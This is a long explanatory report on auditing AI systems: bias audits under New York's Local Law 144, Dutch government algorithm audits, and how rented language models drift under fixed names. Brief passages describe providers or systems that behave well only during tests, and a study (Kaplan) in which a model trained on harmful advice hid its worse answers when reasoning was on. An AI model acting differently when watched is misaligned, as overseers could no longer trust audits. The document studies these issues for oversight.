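An error budget limits the chance of releasing a bad version but not the amount of harm that version does. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) borrows measures of harm from finance and decision theory for medical AI. One is the average harm in the worst 5% of cases. Another, regret, adds up how much worse the results of the decisions taken are than those of the best possible decisions. In a constructed 12-month example, a model's AUC stays around 0.83, so an ordinary check shows no problem. But its predicted risks drift away from the true ones, and the worst-case measure rises from 0.08 to 0.28. Both exceed their safety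 limits by month six.

Regret is the hardest of these measures to use because it depends on how the other decision would have turned out, and nobody knows that for a rejected applicant.

### A minimum report for each update

A regulator could ask for most of this information on a single page. Technical documentation under the AI Act must already describe relevant changes during a system's life, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* suggests recording the date, the responsible person and the justification for each one. A fixed set of comparisons would be a useful addition. The table uses invented figures to show what a report on the hiring tool might contain. The score is the share of applicant pairs that the tool ranks in the same order as the recruiters' ratings.

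| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrained on February ratings; date, reason and name of the person who approved it |
| New version on new data | 0.74 |
| Previous version on new data | 0.73 |
| Previous version on old data | 0.70 |
| Original version on new data | 0.76 |
| New version on earlier test sets | 0.69 to 0.72, each listed separately |
| Largest loss for any group of applicants | 0.01 |
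| Rules set before testing | Loss of at most 0.01 against the previous and original versions; one look at the results |
| Use of the test data | New this month; four candidates tried, three rejected |
| Known outcomes | 5,000 of 50,000 applicants, including 200 interviewed at random |

The provider could truthfully advertise a rise from 0.70 to 0.74. The report shows that 0.03 of that rise came from applicants who were easier to rank and only 0.01 from the model. On the same applicants, the new version is 0.02 worse than the original, so it fails the provider's own rule. The previous version is even worse, so reverting to it would not solve the problem.

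The report also needs margins of error, because differences this small could easily be due to chance, especially among the 200 randomly chosen applicants. The provider could combine several months of random interviews before deciding. Under the procedure Zhang and colleagues propose, a version stays out of use until it passes testing, and another attempt requires either new test data or a plan, made in advance, for repeated testing.

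## Who audits deployed systems, and what audits have found

An audit requires an auditor who works separately from the people who built the system, a criterion to judge the system against, access to the evidence, and a consequence if the system falls short. The one-page report on the hiring tool would not be an audit, because the provider would be writing about its own product.

People often use the word "audit" for other activities. A test produces a measurement, such as an error rate, and anybody can run one. An impact assessment, like the questionnaire that Canadian departments fill in, predicts a system's effects before it goes into use. In certification, an authorised body states that a product or company meets a standard, and it may rely on an audit to do so. In monitoring, an operator watches its own system. An auditor can draw on all of these but has to reach an independent finding.

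### Who can examine a system

| Examiner | Independence | Usual access | If the system falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | None, unless a separate internal team does the work | Everything | The provider decides |
| Authorised certification body | Separate company, but the provider chooses and pays it | Documents, tests and, where needed, the model | It refuses or withdraws the certificate |
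| Market regulator | Public authority | Whatever the law lets it demand | It can order corrections, fine the company or ban sales |
| State audit office | Independent of the departments it examines | Government records, systems and staff | It reports to parliament and the public |
| Outside researchers | Usually independent of the provider | The product itself and published documents | They publish |

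The people with the most access to a system tend to be the least independent of it. Vadlamani and colleagues add that outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that never appears in controlled tests, so even an internal team with full access can miss things.

A market surveillance authority that examines a hiring tool under the EU's AI Act gets full access to the documentation and the training data. It can get the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have not been enough.

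### What each level of access reveals

An auditor who can only query a system can still learn a lot about its behaviour. In tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, paired applications exposed most of the hidden biases, and an auditor could use the same method on the hiring tool. Without pairs, the audit takes longer. If the tool shortlists 25% of men and 20% of equally qualified women, the auditor needs about 1,100 applications from each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

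Queries don't show who applied or whether recruiters followed the ranking. A provider might also cheat, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests.

Records show what happened to real applicants and, if overrides were logged, how often recruiters overruled the tool. An auditor who has the model and its training data can look for causes. For example, the auditor might find that most of the ratings came from three recruiters at one company, and could retrain the model without those ratings to see what changes.

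Some faults lie outside the model. If a former employee can still log in and change the tool's settings, an auditor will find out only by examining the organisation that runs it.

### New York's yearly bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it made the city the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. Each violation carries a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per day.

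The auditor compares how people of different sexes, races and ethnicities fare. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group to get the impact ratio. Suppose a tool advances 100 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women. The rates are 25% and 22%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.22 ÷ 0.25 = 0.88.

Federal employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, though publishing that figure may expose the employer to a lawsuit under other laws.

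Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students posing as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and had found 44 reports by November 2024, containing 116 audits of individual tools. The reports covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

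Nobody can tell from these figures how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's ranking 45% of the weight and a recruiter's opinion 55% is exempt, while a competitor that uses the same tool with the weights reversed needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Some employers also stopped using the tools, as Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported, even though the city was not enforcing the law.

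The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called its enforcement "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarizes the main results for July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

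Even the Comptroller's higher count includes only employers that had published something. The department had relied on complaints to find employers that had published nothing, but applicants can't complain about a tool if they don't know it ranked them.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement, though their firm sells these audits and would benefit. A better sign of stronger enforcement is that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), algorithmic decision-making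 was a focus of the commissioner's first ten months.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

State audit offices check how governments spend money and carry out their own policies, and several now examine AI. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) began by writing an audit framework, because the Dutch government had no common set of basic requirements for algorithms. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) presented the framework and concluded that the government's algorithms were built around its own interests more than those of citizens. The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT management and ethics, as shown in the contents of the Court's Dutch-language report on the next stage.

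The Netherlands Court of Audit then applied the framework to nine algorithms at nine organisations and reported the results in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). Three algorithms passed, including one used to decide whether people are medically fit to drive. The police's Crime Anticipation System, which forecast where and when crime was likely, failed partly because nobody checked it for bias. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm used to judge passport photographs and could not verify for itself that the judgements were correct, which could lead to discrimination.

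Other failures had little to do with AI. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data, a problem that querying the algorithm from outside could not have revealed.

The Court chose the nine algorithms by risk analysis, according to *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), so the two-thirds failure rate in this sample is not an estimate for the Dutch government as a whole. The sample included both simple and complex algorithms, and most of the Court's tests would suit an ordinary computer program as well as a learned model.

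By the end of 2023 the interior ministry had acted on eight of the ten recommendations that the Court made in 2021 and 2022, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Ministerie van BZK*. The ministry had opened a public register of algorithms and published guidance on using them, but in spring 2024 the register still contained few entries from ministries.

That October, the Netherlands Court of Audit's wider survey, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), found 433 AI systems, past and present, at 70 organisations, with only 5% of them in the register. The organisations reported that they had not weighed the risks of more than half their systems against the benefits. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was performing as hoped, in some cases because nobody had set a goal.

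The police stopped using the Crime Anticipation System in December 2025, more than three and a half years after it failed the audit. Its entry in the government's Algorithm Register, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, attributes the decision to one of the police's own regular evaluations. The entry does not mention the Court's findings, but they may have influenced that evaluation, since the police had set up a working group to follow them up.

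In early 2026, Dutch inspectors found a serious fault in OxRec, another justice algorithm, which the probation service used to estimate the risk that an offender would commit another crime. OxRec had underestimated that risk, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported. Researchers had warned the justice ministry in 2020 that OxRec's use of postcodes could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling. An audit limited to that warning could have missed the errors in the risk estimates.

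New York's State Comptroller has audited governments' own use of AI as well as their enforcement of rules on others. His 2025 audit of four state agencies found that each was largely left to devise its own approach to AI, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*. A follow-up on New York City found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023. It still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal way for the public to raise concerns, Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reported. A law required the city to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026. By September the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing about the office's work.

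### Do audits make deployers accountable?

The results from New York and the Netherlands cast doubt on every part of the case for mandatory audits. Supporters expect an auditor to examine the systems that matter, measure something connected with the harm, and report bad results honestly. The organisation must then correct the system the auditor examined or stop using it.

New York employers decide for themselves whether the audit requirement in Local Law 144 applies to them, and the Netherlands Court of Audit found that Dutch organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. Publishing an audit can also be riskier for an employer than breaking the law. A year of daily fines for one violation of Local Law 144 comes to at most $547,500, and *Null Compliance* notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer that expects a bad impact ratio might therefore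 reasonably prefer not to calculate it.

A correct audit under Local Law 144 can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. For tools that give scores, the law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, but employers usually interview only those near the top. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, so the audit shows no disparity. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

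Missing data can hide as much. Suppose that in the earlier example, where the ratio was 0.88, another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 66 out of 400, or 16.5%, and the ratio would fall to 0.66. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. When they made this worst-case assumption for each group in turn, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the assumption is unlikely to hold. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, the share was 28%.

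Audits of the same system can also reach opposite verdicts by using different criteria, even when both are sound. ProPublica found that COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The tool's developer replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Vadlamani and colleagues report that they confirmed both claims using an auditing tool called AVOIR.

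An invented example shows how both can be true. Two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second are later arrested. The tool labels 50 people in the first group high-risk, of whom 30 are arrested, and 20 in the second, of whom 12 are arrested. A high-risk label is therefore right 60% of the time in both groups. But the tool wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in the first group who are not arrested (40%), and only 8 of the 80 in the second (10%). An auditor can calculate both measures, but somebody else has to decide which one to judge the tool by.

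New York's auditors must have no financial interest in the employer or the result, but the employer selects and pays them. Almost all the employers that published audits in both 2023 and 2024 kept the same auditor. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no audit in which that firm had failed a tool. The law allows auditors to use invented applicants when there is too little real data, and some did. In one case a program had generated the applicants' scores at random, so the result was not evidence about the tool.

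However, auditors did publish unfavourable figures, with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. *Null Compliance* had earlier found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8, but a typical report in its sample contained about 30 ratios, so the other 4% amounts to roughly one low ratio per report. Some low ratios are due to chance. In a group of ten applicants, one more rejection lowers the group's ratio by 0.4 if the most successful group has a selection rate of 25%.

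Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to act on audit results. It relies on applicants to read the audit and avoid unfair employers, but few people looking for work can be that selective. The notice must tell applicants how to request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

The Netherlands Court of Audit can't order anyone to change an algorithm either. In 2022, the minister responsible for digitisation promised immediate action, but the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". It also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

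An audit covers a system at one point in time, and the system can change afterwards. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 were followed by a new one in 2024, and some of those appeared to use data from the same period as the year before. Without a version number, the researchers often couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the applicants were different or because the vendor had replaced the model. Several employers or auditors also posted the new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier result.

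### Accreditation, continuous auditing and protected access

Defenders of audits can reply that most of these faults come from one badly drafted city law. Gerchick and colleagues propose inexpensive repairs. Employers would send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep them all on one public site. Each audit would include the tool's version and the period its data came from, and nobody could overwrite old audits. These changes would make it far easier to compare years, but they would not produce audits from employers that consider themselves exempt.

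Accreditation controls who can audit. A public body checks an auditor's competence and independence before allowing it to work. The AI Act requires something similar for the bodies that will certify high-risk products. The EU's Digital Services Act also bars the largest online platforms from using the same auditor for more than ten years running or paying a fee that depends on the result. But the platforms still choose their auditors, and even an accredited auditor will produce a weak audit if it applies a weak criterion. A regulator could go further by assigning auditors itself and charging companies a fixed fee.

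The same Act partly supplies the missing duty to act. If the audit is not wholly positive, the platform has a month to state how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. A deployer of a hiring tool could easily meet such a duty. The regulator would then have a written promise to enforce, but it would also need staff to read these statements. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has called the slow preparation for the AI Act worrying and asked the government to invest in supervisors' capacity.

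Continuous auditing replaces the yearly inspection with checks that run all the time. Foalem and colleagues distinguish it from continuous monitoring, in which managers check their own operations, because a separate audit function assesses the risks and controls. For the hiring tool, an outside auditor could receive every new version, run it on applications the provider has never seen, and check the live logs each week for differences between groups. Checking live decisions would make it harder for a provider to behave well only during tests.

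Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to treat this as a statistical problem and estimate the risk that a system is breaking a limit. They also point out new sources of error. The software that sorts live data to find cases within the audit's scope can sort them wrongly. If one AI model checks another, somebody has to audit the checker. Independence may suffer too, because an auditor that is connected to the provider's systems all year and helps design the checks can end up judging its own work.

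Outside researchers don't rely on the provider for income, but they often need its permission to test a system. Many companies' terms of service forbid automated testing, and a company can close the account of anyone it catches. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers demand data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. It doesn't require providers of hiring tools to share data unless they also run one of those platforms. A law could protect good-faith testing of hiring tools and require providers to offer researchers a test account. Researchers could then submit thousands of paired applications, though they would still need the employer's records to learn who got interviews.

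## How long an audit stays true when a provider controls the model

An audit is most likely to go out of date unnoticed when an organisation rents its model, which is the usual way to use large commercial language models. The model runs on the provider's computers, and the customer's software requests it by a name such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. An employer whose hiring tool works this way answers to applicants and regulators for the results, but the provider decides which model the name refers to. The yearly audits under New York's Local Law 144 make sense only if the tool behaves much the same all year.

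*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) defines the temporal validity of an audit result as the period during which it accurately describes what the audited model name returns. A provider can end that period through version drift or product drift. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it serves it, for instance by altering a safety filter, a default setting or the software that runs the model. In product drift, the provider puts a different model behind the name or removes the model altogether.

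Anthropic's Fable 5 came back in July 2026, after the American export order, with the same parameters but a new safety filter, an example of version drift. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, an example of product drift. The old name still works, but customers who use it no longer reach the model described in a September audit of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

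### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early and widely known study of such changes, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of programming answers that ran as written and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. Many people misread these results as proof that GPT-4 had become worse.

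*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the first version of the study, objected that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability. That version had tested only prime numbers, so "prime" was always the right answer. The reply added 500 composite numbers and found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite", so by this test neither model could tell primes from composites.

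When Chen and colleagues later included composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy still fell. Their result may differ from the reply's because the reply left out any number with a factor below 30, while the study included numbers such as 16,450, which is obviously even. The objection about programming was clearly right. The June model had added formatting marks around its code, and once the researchers removed them, 70% of its answers passed the tests, compared with 52% in March.

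For an audit, however, a model's behaviour matters more than its capability. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code unedited would have seen its success rate fall to 10%, regardless of what the model could do. The reply accepts this and warns that such changes can break products built on a model.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers vary when the same model version is run twice. On opinion questions, two runs of GPT-3.5 disagreed 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, far more than chance variation would explain. But OpenAI had labelled these as different versions, so the study could not show whether a model changes while its name stays the same.

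*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared its October 2025 tests of ChatGPT-5 with August results from the SpiralBench test. Both sets of results were for the same model name, but OpenAI can point that name to updated models. Harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones about tenfold in August, and by October that ratio had roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o behaved much the same both times.

### A fairness test repeated after a year

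Facchini tested a model with a fixed, dated name. The task was to act as a venture capitalist, read a short pitch for a language-learning app, decide whether to invest, and name an amount in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The 36 names signalled two genders and six origins. The universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, or three less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged all 216 combinations 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

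Facchini ran the test on four models in September 2025 and on six in September 2026. In October 2026, the six models judged the original pitch again, along with five new pitches. One of the six was a newer version by then. The tests took 248,400 calls in total to models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and, from 2026, Anthropic.

By the second round, Google and Mistral had retired their original models, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the access route Facchini used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name. GPT-4.1 invested every time, so the effects are on how much it invested. Facchini measures them with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the amounts vary). By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect.

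| Effect on GPT-4.1's investment | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name (compared with White American) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma name (compared with White American) | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese university (compared with American) | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university (compared with American) | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

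The preference for elite universities shrank from €16,950 to €12,966, and the advantage of French names disappeared. Together, the nine effects Facchini measured changed more than chance would readily explain (*p* = 0.005).

It is less certain which individual effects changed. If every call counts as a separate observation, four of the nine changes are statistically significant, including those for elite universities and French names. But the 5,400 calls use only 36 names, and a model's response to one name can be mistaken for a response to a whole group. When Facchini treated the names as the independent units and corrected for testing nine effects, no individual change remained significant.

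The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch, with *d* between 0.17 and 0.88. It also appeared in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and was statistically significant in 33. The other three all involved GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newer model. Facchini used the preference as a large, measurable effect to follow over time. Facchini does not call it unfair, since education is not a protected characteristic and may have some bearing on a founder's prospects.

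Its size varied considerably when a provider's new model took over from the old one.

| Provider | Gap in euros, original | Gap in euros, successor | *d*, original | *d*, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12,966 | 24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | 32,141 | 21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 31,421 | 75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 24,084 | 19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The gap in euros and *d* can move in opposite directions. Mistral's gap shrank in euros, but the standard deviation of its amounts fell from €106,000 to €39,000, so *d* more than doubled. An auditor who reported only one measure could describe the successor as better or worse, depending on which one they reported.

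DeepSeek's preference for founders from elite universities shifted from the amount of funding to the decision to fund. The original model funded these founders seven percentage points more often than others, and its successor 33 points more often. Among funded founders, however, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. A test limited to funded founders would have shown an improvement.

Replacing a model could substantially change the result of an audit under the formula used for New York's Local Law 144. The published funding rates give an impact ratio of 0.89 for the original model, which funded about 62% of elite founders and 56% of the others, and 0.63 for its successor, which funded about 91% and 57%. The law does not cover educational background, but if the two groups had been men and women, the ratio would have dropped from above the four-fifths mark to well below it.

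### How far the evidence goes

These results are limited because only one name could be tested again after a year. The 2025 software also did not record which model answered each call, and OpenAI's billing history no longer goes back that far, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 gave those answers is the program that made the calls. The prompts from both years are identical to the last character, which rules out a change of wording.

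Facchini could not identify the cause of the change in GPT-4.1. OpenAI may have served the same model differently or replaced it without notice, and the answers alone can't show which. Facchini finalized the main hypotheses after collecting the data from the first two rounds, so those rounds show only that the data fit the theory. Facchini did predict, before collecting the data, that the preference would hold across different pitches. For three of the four successors, the measurements were a year apart, which may explain some of the difference.

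Each run was repeated only once, so it is hard to know how much an unchanged model varies. Under the higher standard that Kaplan (2026) sets in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a tester should compare two samples from the same model to confirm that the difference is close to zero, check that the test detects changes of known size, and state how large a change it could miss. Facchini partly meets this standard. GPT-4.1's preference for elite universities moved by only 0.01 between September and October 2026, compared with 0.10 over the preceding year. Facchini could also rule out a change of 0.20 or more for five of the nine effects, but could not rule out a change of 0.10 for any of them.

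The results for Claude Fable 5.1 call for caution. Its preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same name and settings, a larger change than GPT-4.1 showed in a year. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company changed something or the model varies that much on its own.

### How much notice providers give

Facchini also read the public documentation and contracts of the five providers and Together AI.

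| Company | Minimum notice promised for standard models | What happened to a tested model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1: only the removal date is on record |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still available |

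In both cases where Facchini could compare a promise with what happened, the provider gave half the notice it had promised. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum that this came "without required notice". OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons, but the company gave no reason. It did give the promised six months' notice for GPT-5.1, according to its list of retirements. ChatGPT app users can get much less notice. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from the app on 13 February.

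None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same, and all of them let the company change or discontinue the service. Most notice periods appear in documentation that the company can edit. Anthropic promises unconditionally that a dated model name will keep referring to the same model, but the promise does not cover its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that these changes can alter the output of an unchanged model. Large customers may have negotiated better terms in private contracts, which Facchini did not see.

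### The theory of evidence anchoring

Facchini's explanation, called evidence anchoring, depends on whether a property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. For rented models, the argument runs as follows:

1. A property that a whole class of models shares persists when the provider changes the model.
2. Evidence about one particular model expires through drift, even if the property persists.
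3. Neither the customer nor the regulator can see from the audit or from the model's responses when this happens, and nothing obliges the provider to tell them.
4. A customer that relies on such an audit is therefore answering for a model it does not control, with evidence about a model that may no longer be in use.

The preference for elite universities persisted, and so did a smaller preference for female founders, which appeared in all 16 runs. The advantage for French names did not last, even in the one model whose name stayed the same. An auditor can't tell whether an effect will last without testing several models over time. Facchini suggests that models share the preference for elite universities because they learned from similar records of past investors' choices, but did not test this explanation.

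How long evidence stays valid depends partly on how precise it is. A fund that learned in 2025 that GPT-4.1 favours elite universities could still rely on that finding a year later, but not on the measured gap of €16,950, because the next measurement was €12,966. Rules that set a numerical limit require the more precise kind of evidence.

An audit is clearly out of date once the provider retires or replaces the model. It is harder to tell how often a model changes while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports hourly monitoring of 189 rented models over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a model would have a 58% chance of changing at least once in the year after an audit. But the rate, and therefore the customer's risk, differed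 greatly between providers, from 2.2 changes per model per year at Fireworks to none across the 19 OpenAI models.

The same research shows that outsiders can often detect a change in the model's responses. The monitoring program sent the letter "x" and asked for a single word fragment, along with the probabilities the model had assigned to the most likely fragments. These probabilities fluctuate a little between requests, so the program compared each day's averages with the next day's and flagged unusually large jumps. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about 14 cents a year.

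Only 23% of the models the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for the rest, which uses prompts on which two replies are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the model makes one of the replies stop appearing. In 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes in 8 of 53 rented models. One of these changes matched an entry in Together AI's public change log, which showed that the company had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

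A customer can find out that something has changed, but not what, or whether the model's bias changed too. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The argument that providers have no obligation to tell customers about changes is much stronger than the argument that customers can't detect them.

### Remedies and who would pay

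An auditor could test whole families of models on the same cases and repeat the test with every new release. A fund that read Facchini's results would have known about the preference for elite universities, whichever provider it chose. One such audit could serve thousands of customers, so a public body could reasonably pay for it, or providers could share the cost through a fee. But such an audit mostly shows the direction of an effect. For most of the models, the size of the preference varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 from one pitch to another, so each customer would still have to test its own use.

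A provider could stamp every response with the version that produced it. This should take the provider modest engineering work, and the customer would have to store the stamps. A useful stamp would identify the safety filter, the serving software and the settings as well as the model version. The model's name alone is not enough, because in Facchini's two runs of Claude Fable 5.1 the responses carried the same model name in both runs although the results had changed.

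Kaplan's experiments show why the settings matter. He trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to test questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests looked no worse than those of a model trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, its answers were clearly worse. If a company audits a model with reasoning on and later shortens the reasoning to save money, the audit may no longer hold, even with identical parameters.

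Customers could also repeat an audit whenever the model changes, as well as once a year. A retirement notice, a redirect, a new version stamp or an alarm from a monitoring program would each trigger a new audit. Google redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash eight weeks after releasing it, so a yearly audit could have stayed formally valid for about ten months after the model was gone. The EU's test of substantial modification might not catch such a replacement, because the company selling the system may have planned for it.

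Repeated audits would cost the customer most, and small employers could hardly afford them. The company that sells a hiring tool can pay more easily because it can test each new model once for all its customers. It would not need a full audit after every alarm, since these monitors can react to a single step of further training. A sensible first response would be to rerun a fixed set of saved cases and order a full audit only if the results move beyond a limit set in advance. A yearly audit is still worth keeping, even without an alarm, because applicants change even when the model doesn't.

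Monitoring also needs some cooperation from providers. A dishonest provider could recognise the test requests and answer them with the old model. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens (word fragments) of output from GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter. This blocked the cheapest form of the test on OpenRouter, but not on OpenAI's own service.

Legally binding notice would put the cost on providers, which would have to keep old models running on computers they could use for new ones. They would probably pass some of it on in higher prices. Facchini emphasises that no provider's notice period covers a full year, but customers don't need a year, only enough time to test the successor and switch. Each round of Facchini's calls took no more than two days, so three months may be enough for many customers if the notice is certain and the successor is already available for testing.

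A provider can't give notice of every change, because it has to be able to close a security hole at once and can't announce a fault it hasn't noticed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but the company did not start the investigation that found the bugs until late that month. At the worst point, the problems affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Chauvin and colleagues.

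An organisation can avoid most of these problems by running its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published. It can then keep the audited version for as long as it likes, because nobody else can replace it. But it has to pay for computers, staff and security, and it has to find and fix faults that a provider would otherwise handle. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company does not give the same protection. Of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected, 34 were in open-weight models that other companies hosted. An employer that hires a few people a year could not justify the expense of running its own copy, but a company selling a hiring tool to thousands of employers might.
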